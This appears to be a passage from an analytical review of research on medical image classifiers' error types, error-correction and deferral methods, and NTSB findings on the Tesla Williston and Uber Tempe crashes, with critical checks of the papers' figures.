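The results for breast tissue mean very little. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 339 malignant images, of which the ResNet-50 would have missed ten with focal loss and eight with the new loss, while the ViT would have missed three and two. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report the ViT's change as a 33% reduction, but it may be a single image. The networks also hardly recognized some of the eight tissue types. Their macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common classes equal weight, was between 0.10 and 0.28. Networks this poor can still have a low critical error rate, since one that always answered with the same common cancer would have a rate of zero.

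The largest relative reduction, 92%, came from the ViT on prostate tissue, which went from missing about one cancer image in nine to missing fewer than one in 100. But its accuracy fell from 71.1% to 57.8%, and its macro F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.44. The paper doesn't report how many false alarms this network raised, so the drop in accuracy could come from healthy tissue flagged as cancer, from cancers given the wrong grade, or from both. The new loss function puts no extra penalty on a wrong grade.

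For skin lesions, the paper gives more detail on the ResNet-50, including several other losses and settings. The critical error rates correspond to the following numbers of missed cancers among 307 malignant lesions:

| Training loss | Critical error rate | Missed cancers | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 39.41% | 121 | 0.692 |
| Cross-entropy | 39.09% | 120 | 0.649 |
| New loss, α = 10, β = 10 | 32.57% | 100 | 0.650 |
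| Class weights | 25.73% | 79 | 0.633 |
| New loss, α = 5, β = 20 | 18.24% | 56 | 0.595 |
| New loss, α = 1, β = 20 | 3.58% | 11 | 0.455 |

With α = 1, the loss puts no extra penalty on false alarms. The network then missed only 11 cancers, but according to Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, it had learned to label most lesions "malignant". Setting both penalties to 10 helped less than ordinary class weights. The ratio between the penalties seems to matter more than their size, as expected, since the method works by making some images count more than others.

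Class weights may also be a stronger alternative than this table shows, because the experiment based them only on how rare each lesion type was. Weights based on how harmful each mistake is might have reduced missed cancers further, but the paper doesn't test any.

### Different errors, not fewer

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also counted the ResNet-50's errors on skin lesions by type:

| | Focal loss | New loss |
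|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 121 | 56 |
| False alarms | 176 | 252 |
| All superclass-crossing errors | 297 | 308 |
| Errors within a superclass | 113 | 109 |

The new loss prevented 65 missed cancers but caused 76 more false alarms, and superclass-crossing errors became slightly more common. Because the loss changed the direction of these errors without reducing their number, it didn't make the network's errors more human-like, even by the paper's own definition.

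The change very probably made the classifier's mistakes less harmful. It produced about 1.2 more false alarms for each additional cancer it caught, and few people would refuse that exchange. With the paper's penalties of 20 for a missed cancer and 5 for a false alarm, the weighted total falls from 3,300 to 2,380. Patients who get an unnecessary biopsy are still harmed. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates call the extra work negligible next to a missed cancer, but they also warn of needless biopsies and of doctors who start ignoring frequent alerts. They recommend using the system to pick out cases for an expert to check, not to make diagnoses alone.

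However, these counts don't fit the reported accuracies. Total errors rise only from 410 to 417. For seven extra errors to lower accuracy from 80.9% to 76.1%, the test set would need to have about 146 images, which is impossible with more than 400 errors. The missed cancers match the critical error rates, so the doubt is mainly about the other counts. If the accuracies are right, the new loss caused more additional errors than the table shows, and some of them may be false alarms.

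### Whether a lower threshold would do as well

Reducing missed cancers by accepting more false alarms doesn't require a new loss function. With a network trained on cross-entropy, a low enough threshold for flagging lesions would bring the critical error rate down to 18%, or to 3.6%. The methods should be judged by how many false alarms each causes for the same number of missed cancers.

The paper compares the new loss with four other losses but reports no results with a shifted threshold. From the top to the bottom of the table of losses for skin lesions, missed cancers and macro F1 mostly fall together. Gradually lowering the threshold of a single network would be expected to produce the same pattern.

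A fair and easy test would be to lower the threshold of the network trained with cross-entropy until it raised 252 false alarms on the same lesions, then count the cancers it still missed. If it missed 56 or fewer, the new loss would have no advantage at that setting. Repeating this at many thresholds would show whether either method is better at all of them.

The new loss could work better than a lower threshold, which doesn't change how a network ranks lesions from least to most suspicious. Training can change which features the network learns, and so might move some melanomas above the moles that resemble them. The only evidence from a threshold in a comparable system is inconclusive. When MDSkin-Net, the skin lesion system described earlier, used a lower threshold, it raised about two extra false alarms for each additional cancer it caught, compared with 1.2 for the new loss. But the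 networks and test images were different, and MDSkin-Net was already missing fewer cancers before its threshold was lowered.

However, Karthik and colleagues applied the expected-cost rule to an ordinary network, using distances in a category tree as the costs. The network then ranked related classes higher than the specially trained networks did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

A clinic can also change a threshold quickly when its patients or its supply of dermatologists changes, while changing the penalties in a loss means retraining the network. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates present the new loss as simpler to run than their method of correcting a trained network's suspect predictions, because it needs no second classifier, but a threshold doesn't need one either.

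## Correcting suspected non-human errors after training

A developer can also correct a trained network's predictions without changing the network. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates add two small models that flag suspect predictions and move some of them to the other superclass. This takes about 0.1 milliseconds per picture, less than 2% of the network's own running time. On skin lesions, the method cut errors between superclasses by a third, entirely by reducing false alarms.

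### How the pipeline changes an answer

1. A ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy gives every class a probability and answers with the most probable one.
2. An error detector guesses from these probabilities whether the answer is wrong. If it guesses "correct", the answer stands.
3. For a suspected error, a second model guesses whether the error crosses superclasses. If it guesses "no", the answer also stands, because the network's next choice might be worse.
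4. If both models guess "yes", the pipeline switches to the most probable class in the other superclass.

Both added models are gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the probability of melanoma is above 0.4. Boosting adds many small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.

Suppose the network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.42 for melanoma, 0.36 for nevus, 0.15 for benign keratosis and 0.07 for basal cell carcinoma, so it predicts melanoma. If both added models output "yes", the pipeline compares only the two benign types and predicts nevus. That is correct if the lesion is a nevus, and an error within the superclass if it is a benign keratosis. But if the lesion is a melanoma, the pipeline misses a cancer that the network had classified correctly.

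With two superclasses, switching a superclass-crossing error always puts the answer in the right superclass, but switching any other answer creates one. The pipeline therefore reduces superclass-crossing errors only if they make up more than half of the answers it switches.

### Tests on pets, skin and prostate tissue

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tested the pipeline on the web pictures of 37 pet breeds, on skin lesions from ISIC 2018 and on prostate tissue from SICAPv2. They scored the added models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well yes-or-no guesses match the truth:

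$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

For the error detector, $TP$ is the number of wrong answers it flags and $FN$ the number it misses. $FP$ is the number of correct answers it flags and $TN$ the number it doesn't flag. A perfect detector has an MCC of 1, and one that flags at random has an MCC of about 0. Unlike accuracy, the MCC can't be high just because a detector almost never flags anything.

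The numbers of flagged answers in the table are estimates based on the paper's other detection scores.

| | Pets | Skin lesions | Prostate tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 18,500 | 1,512 | 2,122 |
| Accuracy before correction | 76.9% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| Wrong answers | 4,280 | 314 | 670 |
| Wrong answers flagged | about 1,220 | about 121 | about 64 |
| Correct answers flagged | about 750 | about 60 | about 67 |
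| MCC of the error detector | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| MCC of the error-type model | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Superclass-crossing errors | 1,843 → 1,702 | 220 → 145 | 191 → 167 |
| Accuracy after correction | 77.6% | 83.5% | 69.2% |

The detectors missed most errors in all three tests. On prostate tissue, the detector correctly judged whether the classifier's answer was right for 68.3% of the images, compared with the 68.4% it would have scored by assuming that every answer was correct.

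The error-type model scores high on prostate tissue because the task is easy. There is only one non-cancerous class, so a wrong answer of "non-cancerous" must be a missed cancer. Treating every wrong answer of "cancer" as only a wrong grade would then sort 615 of the 670 errors correctly, or 91.8%, compared with the 91.9% the paper reports for the trained model.

### Which errors the pipeline removed

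The totals combine errors in opposite directions, which changed by very different amounts:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cats classified as dogs | 848 | 705 |
| Dogs classified as cats | 995 | 997 |
| Skin: false alarms | 153 | 75 |
| Skin: missed cancers | 67 | 70 |
| Prostate: false alarms | 55 | 52 |
| Prostate: missed cancers | 136 | 115 |

On skin lesions, the corrected network raised 78 fewer false alarms but missed three more cancers. That increase is too small to show that the pipeline generally causes missed cancers, but nothing in the test suggests that it prevents them. The paper describes the 64 additional correct answers as 64 more patients correctly diagnosed. All 64 had benign lesions, because the network misdiagnosed 97 malignant lesions both before and after correction.

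Errors within a superclass rose from 94 to 105. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates call this a good sign, since it could mean that missed cancers had become confusions between two types of cancer. But on skin lesions, the increase was entirely among benign types. Confusions between types of cancer fell from 30 to 27, and missed cancers rose by three. Their explanation fits the results on prostate tissue, where the model missed 21 fewer cancers. Of those 21, it classified 13 correctly and recognized eight as cancer but gave them the wrong grade.

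Whether the pipeline made skin lesion classification safer depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. It removed 26 false alarms for every additional missed cancer, so it did more good than harm unless a missed cancer is more than 26 times as bad. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates) penalizes a missed cancer four times as heavily as a false alarm, and by that measure the pipeline clearly helped. But the same paper calls missed cancers "fatal" and false alarms "clinically fail-safe", and the 34.1% reduction in what the correction paper calls dangerous errors came entirely from removing false alarms.

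The prostate result is better evidence of improved safety, because missed cancers fell by 15% without an increase in false alarms. But the change is small, and the detector barely beat chance to begin with. The images also show patches of tissue, so the 21 fewer misses don't necessarily correspond to 21 patients.

### What the detectors learn from

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained both added models on the ResNet-50's outputs for its own training pictures. A network usually makes fewer errors on those pictures, and is more confident about them, than on new ones. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), for example, a network trained on CIFAR-100 classified 95.6% of its training pictures correctly, but only 66.0% of pictures kept out of training. A detector trained on a network's outputs for its training pictures would have few errors to learn from, and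 might flag too few errors on new ones. This could explain why the prostate detector flagged only about 131 answers when 670 were wrong.

The obvious remedy is to train the detector on pictures that the network hasn't learned from. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) reports that developers usually do this for assessors, models that predict how well another model will perform on a given case. But pictures kept out of training are scarce, and an accurate network makes very few errors on a small sample. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* found that training the detector on a held-out 10% of the pictures gave worse results than training it on the network's own training pictures in five of six tests. The exception was CIFAR-100, where the network often failed on new pictures. The skin and prostate networks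 were wrong on 21% and 32% of new pictures, so held-out training might well help there too.

The added models also receive only the network's probabilities, which are seven numbers for each skin lesion. If a colored patch makes the network confident that a melanoma is a mole, the added models can't distinguish that melanoma from a real mole with the same probabilities.

The highest of these probabilities probably contains most of the information useful for finding errors. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compared several warning scores for a ten-class network. Ranking the answers by their highest probability gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability. Adding a score based on the network's internal features made error detection worse.

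The correction paper compares its detector with a rule that flags every answer with below-average confidence, measured by the classifier's highest probability. On skin lesions, this rule would have caught about 225 of the 314 errors and flagged about 280 correct answers. The trained detector flagged 181 answers, of which about 120 were errors and about 60 were correct. The paper presents the detector's higher precision (0.67 against 0.45) as an advantage, but a stricter confidence threshold would also flag fewer correct answers. A fair comparison would flag the 181 least confident answers and count how many were wrong.

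Another way to look for errors is to alter the picture slightly and check whether the answer changes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested this with small rotations, blur, noise and three other changes. It scored each method by AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ordinary pictures, checking for changes did worse than using the network's confidence in its answer for every family of networks. For one family it scored 0.057 lower while taking 8 to 15 times as much computing.

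The check did help when something had distorted the network's confidence. It distinguished adversarially attacked pictures from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. A score below 0.5 means the network was usually more confident about the attacked pictures. A detector that relies on probabilities would tend to miss these errors, even though they are the clearest examples of non-human ones.

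### Simpler corrections

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also trained a ResNet-50 to answer only "benign" or "malignant". It classified 89.4% of the skin lesions correctly, compared with 85.5% for the original network and 90.4% for the pipeline. Asking the simpler question gave about four-fifths of the pipeline's improvement. The remaining difference is about 15 images and might have been reversed by a different random choice of test images. The paper doesn't report how many of this network's errors were false alarms and how many were missed cancers. Unlike the pipeline, the network can't name the type of lesion, but a clinic could use it alongside one that can.

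A program could also add the probabilities in each superclass and choose the superclass with the larger total. In the example with melanoma at 0.42, the two benign types total 0.51 and the two cancers total 0.49. The program would switch from "melanoma" to "nevus" without using any additional models.

If the probabilities are accurate, the lesion has a 49% chance of being malignant, so neither change would be wise. The expected-cost rule with a threshold of 20% would flag the lesion. The pipeline has no such safeguard, because both added models learn to treat a needless biopsy and a missed cancer as the same kind of error.

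On skin lesions, the pipeline seems to have much the same effect as raising the threshold for classifying a lesion as malignant. The original network classified 86 more lesions as malignant than there were cancers, and the pipeline reduced this excess to five. A higher threshold, which the paper doesn't test, would also have removed false alarms, though it might have missed more cancers.

Jain, Karthik and Gandhi (2023), in *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification*, avoid some of these problems by using a classifier trained on broad groups to amend the answers of one trained on narrow classes. The broad classifier adds new evidence about the picture, which the pipeline's added models don't have. On two large collections of everyday objects and wildlife, the method improved accuracy and brought the wrong answers closer in meaning to the true class.

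*Efficient Constrained Graph Search for Post-hoc Error Correction in Binary Classifiers* (2024) describes a method that searches for a short set of readable rules to correct a trained classifier, with an explicit limit on how much the correction may harm either class. For skin lesions, a developer could set a similar limit on additional missed cancers. The simplest limit would allow the correction to change predictions from benign to malignant but never the reverse. This would have prevented all the new missed cancers, but also the 78-case drop in false alarms.

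### Referring the case to a person

A program can also abstain when an answer is suspect and refer the case to a person instead of switching the answer, as in the earlier example with a penalty for referral. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's "reject option", which formalized the trade-off between errors and declining to answer.

Deferral also depends on whether the person is likely to do better than the network. A lesion that both the network and most dermatologists would misclassify is uncertain, but sending it to a dermatologist may not help. *MPD$^2$-Router* (2026), which assigns suspected glaucoma cases to different experts, distinguishes between a case being uncertain and an expert being likely to do better on it.

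About a third of the skin lesions that the correction pipeline flagged were already classified correctly. Switching a correct answer creates an error, while referring it takes a dermatologist's time and creates an error only if the dermatologist gets it wrong. If a clinic referred all 181 flagged lesions, a dermatologist would review about 121 of the network's 314 errors, but no one would review the other 193. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates plan to combine their corrections with referral for ambiguous cases.

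Recent tests show how abstaining changes the answers that remain. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* combined several models and used their uncertainty to decide which lesions to refer. The table shows the share of each cancer that the system missed among the cases it kept, all from ISIC 2019:

| Cases referred | Melanoma missed | Basal cell carcinoma missed | Squamous cell carcinoma missed |
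|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 7.5% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 7.9% |

False alarms became rarer too. Referral can therefore reduce both missed cancers and false alarms among the remaining cases, unlike lowering the threshold for flagging cancer. But the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, and no doctor diagnosed the referred cases.

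A second skin lesion system, in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, was right for 92.4% of all cases. Its accuracy on the cases it kept rose to 95.1% when it referred 10% of them to a dermatologist, and to 98.2% when it referred 20%. Per 100 lesions, it would make 7.6 errors without referral, and about 1.4 on the 80 it kept after referring 20. The other six or so errors are among the referred lesions, and the dermatologist may or may not avoid them. Telling people that a system has abstained can also affect their decisions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that hospital clinicians left more conditions untreated when told this.

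### When abstaining fails

Abstaining helps only if a model tends to be less certain when it is wrong. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predicted 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from chest X-rays and medical records. The best standard model had an average AUROC of 0.739 for telling patients with a condition from those without it. When it could abstain on uncertain cases, its average over a range of thresholds fell to 0.705. The models were often confidently wrong about rare conditions, so they kept some bad predictions and abstained on good ones. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average with abstention to 0.764.

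This failure could matter in skin cancer diagnosis, because a network trained on far more moles than rare cancers may confidently call a rare cancer benign. Tests of referral therefore need to count missed cancers among the cases that were not referred, as the ISIC 2019 test did.

A change of hospital or camera can also make abstention less reliable. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) compared ways of scoring confidence on four biomedical tasks under many such changes and found that none reliably prevented undetected errors. By contrast, *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* found that abstaining improved the remaining predictions on images of the throat and digestive tract, even when the test images differed from the training images. However, the difference was partly a simulated change in resolution, and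 real differences between hospitals may be harder to handle.

### Asking for a second look

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women who had routine breast cancer screening at 12 German sites. The AI software labeled only the exams it rated clearly normal or highly suspicious. Radiologists still read every exam.

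The software worked as a safety net for exams it rated highly suspicious. A radiologist first read the images without help. If the radiologist found nothing, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert. Among 260,739 women whose radiologists used the software, it showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. If every alert had automatically led to a recall, over 1,600 more women would have come back for tests, though some of them might have had cancers that the radiologists overlooked twice.

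The safety net could only change a reading from normal to suspicious. The software labeled 59.4% of these exams as normal, but radiologists still read them and found 20 cancers among them.

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same number of women. The radiologists chose when to use it, so some unmeasured difference could have contributed to the result. But the randomized MASAI trial, summarized in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, also found more cancers with stable false-positive rates. In that trial, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two.

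## Whether non-human errors are more dangerous

In the German screening program, a radiologist could reject any alert that made no sense. Other classifiers have a less attentive supervisor or none. Some researchers argue that non-human errors are the most dangerous kind because they cause the worst accidents, people can't anticipate them, existing safeguards work mainly against human mistakes, and such errors destroy trust. An opposing argument is that a person who checks a classifier's answers will catch non-human errors but overlook the errors that people also make.

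### Two fatal crashes

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates write that in autonomous driving, "most of the fatal cases are due to non-human errors". They cite no source for this, but give two examples. A Tesla didn't recognize a white truck against a cloudy sky, and an Uber test car didn't recognize a woman crossing the road at night with a bicycle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined both crashes in detail.

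The Tesla crash happened near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016, when a truck turned left across a highway in front of a Model S traveling at 74 mph. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. Tesla's Autopilot was steering the car and controlling its speed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), nothing in the car's data suggests that the system ever identified the truck. Tesla had designed its emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for a truck crossing the road. None of the carmakers that regulators asked had designed their braking for crossing traffic at that time, and a Mercedes that the regulators tested didn't respond effectively to it either.

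The weather was clear, and the sun was high behind the car. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds, but the Tesla driver did not brake or steer. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It had displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel. The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the truck driver failed to yield and the car driver was inattentive, having relied too much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had let him disengage from driving for long periods.

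The Uber crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. The test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the system classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
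|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

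The system detected the woman early enough but never labeled her a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it failed to detect that she was moving across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

When the system finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay out of concern that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers, and it relied on the operator to step in. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Once the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits, so the system sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator had spent five of the last six seconds looking down toward where she kept her phone, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

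The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### Whether the crashes involved non-human errors

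An attentive driver would very probably have noticed the truck and the woman, so both failures were non-human in a broad sense. But neither fits the usual picture of a classifier that confidently names the wrong class. The Tesla system wasn't built to respond to trucks in that position. The truck driver also made a serious mistake in that crash by turning in front of the car despite having a clear view of it.

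In the Uber crash, some of the labels were fairly reasonable, since "bicycle" is partly correct for a person pushing a bicycle. The less human error was that the system lost track of the woman's movement whenever the label changed. A person who can't tell whether a dark shape is a cyclist or a pedestrian can still see that it is moving across the road.

The label "bicycle" might even have been good enough to prevent the crash. When the system first used that label, the car was about 50 meters from the point of impact, according to a rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds. It needed about 42 meters to stop within Uber's own braking limits. The car could have stopped in time if the system had started braking almost at once, but the system would have had to predict that the "bicycle" would continue into the car's lane. Counting wrong labels would not show this, because predicting the woman's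 path mattered more than naming the right class.

Two crashes can't show what causes most fatal ones. Researchers would need a list of all fatal crashes in which automation was in control, and would have to judge for each one whether an attentive driver would have made the same error. The NTSB has investigated other possible examples. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) concerns a Tesla that hit a crash attenuator, a cushion in front of a roadside barrier, in Mountain View, California, in 2018. *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, that closely resembled the one in Williston, with a car again going under a semitrailer and losing its roof. These cases make it harder to dismiss the first two as freak accidents, but crashes that attract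 a federal investigation aren't a random sample.

The NTSB counted 37 other, less serious crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. The drivers who hit it from behind may have been careless, but some could have been surprised by a test car that braked when a person wouldn't have.

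A reliable finding that non-human errors cause most deaths wouldn't show that they are more dangerous than other errors, because they may just be more common. Suppose a driving system makes 900 non-human errors, nine of them fatal, and 100 human-like errors, one of them fatal. Non-human errors then cause 90% of the deaths, but an error of either kind has a 1% chance of being fatal. To compare the danger, researchers also need to count the errors that hurt nobody.

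### Who can anticipate an error

Both driving systems had weaknesses that somebody could have anticipated. Tesla knew what its emergency braking covered, and its manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and to use automatic steering only on limited-access highways. The Williston highway wasn't one, but the system still allowed Autopilot there. Uber could easily have foreseen that people would cross roads away from crosswalks. The NTSB remarks that designers understand the limits of partial automation but the driving public may not. Whether people can anticipate an error therefore depends on who they are and what they have been told.

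People can also learn from experience when a system fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with an online game in which workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer each time. A worker who accepted a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and one who accepted a wrong recommendation lost 16 cents. Workers could also press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability $p$, accepting its answer earns on average

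$$0.04p - 0.16(1-p)$$

dollars, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. To do well, workers had to find out which objects Marvin got wrong.

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game and left out the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. On average, workers came closer to the best possible strategy as they played. They earned more when Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, such as "wrong on red squares", than when a second combination, such as small circles, also caused errors. They also did better when the rule always held, and generally worse when the objects had more visible features.

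Even a simple rule could take a while to learn. In one worker's game, Marvin always failed on small circles. The worker first learned to distrust the small red ones, then lost money on several small blue ones. She took about 45 rounds to work out that the color didn't matter.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates cite this experiment as evidence that people forgive errors more readily when they are predictable or resemble human reasoning. But the experiment measured how much workers earned, not how forgiving they were. It also couldn't test whether human-like errors are easier to learn, because Bansal and colleagues chose the defective objects at random. Workers therefore couldn't judge the objects themselves, and there were no typical human mistakes for Marvin to resemble. The result is about how regular errors are, not how human-like they are.

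Some non-human errors are very regular. If a network classifies every lesion with a colored patch beside it as benign, a clinic that knows this can remove the patches before taking photographs. Human-like errors may follow no simple rule. If a network misses some thin melanomas but catches others that look much the same, its users can't easily predict which ones it will miss, even though dermatologists would find every mistake understandable.

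Learning the rule is much harder outside a game. Marvin's users found out after every round whether they had decided correctly, and a mistake cost them 16 cents. A doctor who trusts a wrong "benign" result may not find out for months, if ever. The Tesla driver had no chance to learn from the first time the car failed to detect a crossing truck. Deliberate attacks are even harder to learn from, because an attacker can change the pattern.

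There is little direct evidence on which kinds of error people anticipate best. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper on human-AI teams, notes that few earlier studies had compared patterns of AI errors. A useful experiment would give people two equally accurate classifiers, one with human-like errors and one with non-human errors that follow equally simple rules, and ask them to predict the next mistake. If people did equally well with both, developers would have more reason to make errors regular than to make them human-like.

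### Safeguards built for human mistakes

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that people have spent centuries building systems to catch their own errors. Casinos rotate dealers because people get careless when they repeat a task for too long. Hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. These measures work because people know roughly when and where mistakes will happen. Human mistakes tend to cluster at the edge of someone's knowledge and increase with tiredness and distraction, and the person often admits to being unsure.

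They write that AI mistakes come at seemingly random times and with full confidence. They focus mainly on language models, the AI behind chatbots, which might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to suggest that cabbages eat goats. Their proposed remedies are to train models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalizing unintelligible ones more heavily, or to build new safeguards suited to the mistakes AI makes.

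This description fits image classifiers less well. Their errors cluster on pictures that people find hard and on pictures that contain a misleading cue. Many classifiers are also less confident when they are wrong. In the melanoma experiment by Maron and colleagues, the network's confidence predicted its errors much better than the dermatologists' confidence predicted theirs. The description fits better when an attacker or a shortcut has made a network confidently wrong.

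Whether an existing safeguard works for machines also depends on whether it addresses the cause of errors or checks the results. Casinos rotate dealers to prevent errors caused by tiredness, which machines don't have. Counting surgical sponges checks the result, so it would work just as well if a robot had left one inside the patient. A biopsy shows whether a lesion is malignant regardless of why the classifier called it suspicious.

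The Uber crash suggests that safeguards designed for human errors can also work against non-human ones. The car was a Volvo that came with automatic emergency braking, designed for drivers who don't notice what is in front of them. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Volvo's system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, the real chance of success was probably lower. Still, the NTSB found that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving.

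The Williston crash is a better example of a missing safeguard. The Tesla's emergency braking was switched on, but like the automation it was supposed to back up, it did not detect crossing traffic.

A second opinion is another safeguard that can lose much of its value with machines, because networks tend to make errors on the same images. The face-matching experiment by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the loss. Across 5,460 pairs of photographs, one model made 231 errors and the other made 269. If these errors had been independent, both models would have been wrong on about 11 pairs, but they were both wrong on 137. Checking against the second model would therefore have missed 59% of the first model's errors. Part of the overlap arises because some pairs are harder than others, but both models had also been trained on the same collection of faces.

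Schneier and Sanders grant that some human safeguards also work for machines, including having a model double-check its work. They also point out that machines can be checked in ways people wouldn't tolerate, such as being asked the same question many times in slightly different forms. For classifiers, the closest equivalent is to alter a picture slightly and see whether the answer changes. In Kalita and Singh's tests, this was worse than the network's own confidence at detecting ordinary errors but much better at detecting attacks.

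### Whether odd errors destroy trust

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates write that studies show people "respond much more negatively to unnatural mistakes". They cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. That finding applies to errors in general and doesn't compare natural errors with unnatural ones. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues, who include Baeza-Yates, still treat it as an open question in their paper on face matching whether this aversion depends on how closely the errors resemble human ones.

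Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues point to one relevant experiment, by Papenmeier and colleagues (2022), in which 225 people used three fictional classifiers online and then judged how accurate each one was. All three were right 73% of the time, but they erred on different kinds of cases (easy, difficult or impossible). Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues report that mistakes on simple cases lowered people's estimates of accuracy notably more than mistakes on harder cases. The estimates also differed significantly from the true accuracy.

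An error on a case that nearly everyone gets right is non-human by the plausibility test, so this result fairly directly supports the claim that such errors reduce trust more than human-like ones do. Müller's railway experiments also support this claim, since implausible misses lowered a system's rating more than plausible ones did. But neither result shows that such errors "destroy" trust. Neither study tested whether people would stop using the system or check it more carefully.

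Less trust in a system isn't necessarily more dangerous. The Tesla and Uber crashes happened because people trusted automation too much. The Tesla driver ignored the road for minutes at a time, and the Uber operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. They might have watched the road more closely if their systems had recently done something absurd. The claim that odd errors destroy trust is therefore in tension with the claim that they cause the worst accidents, at least for systems with a supervisor.

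Lost trust causes harm when the system is better than the person who stops using it. The network Maron and colleagues trained recognized far more melanomas than the dermatologists did. If a dermatologist rejects such a network because it once mistook an obvious mole for a melanoma, some patients may go home with a cancer the network would have caught.

Understandable errors can lead people to trust a classifier too much. People judged Papenmeier's classifiers differently depending on where the errors fell, even though the classifiers were equally accurate. A developer could therefore make a classifier seem more accurate by moving its errors from easy cases to hard ones, without reducing their number. Users would then be more inclined to rely on it, including on the hard cases, where they most need to be careful.

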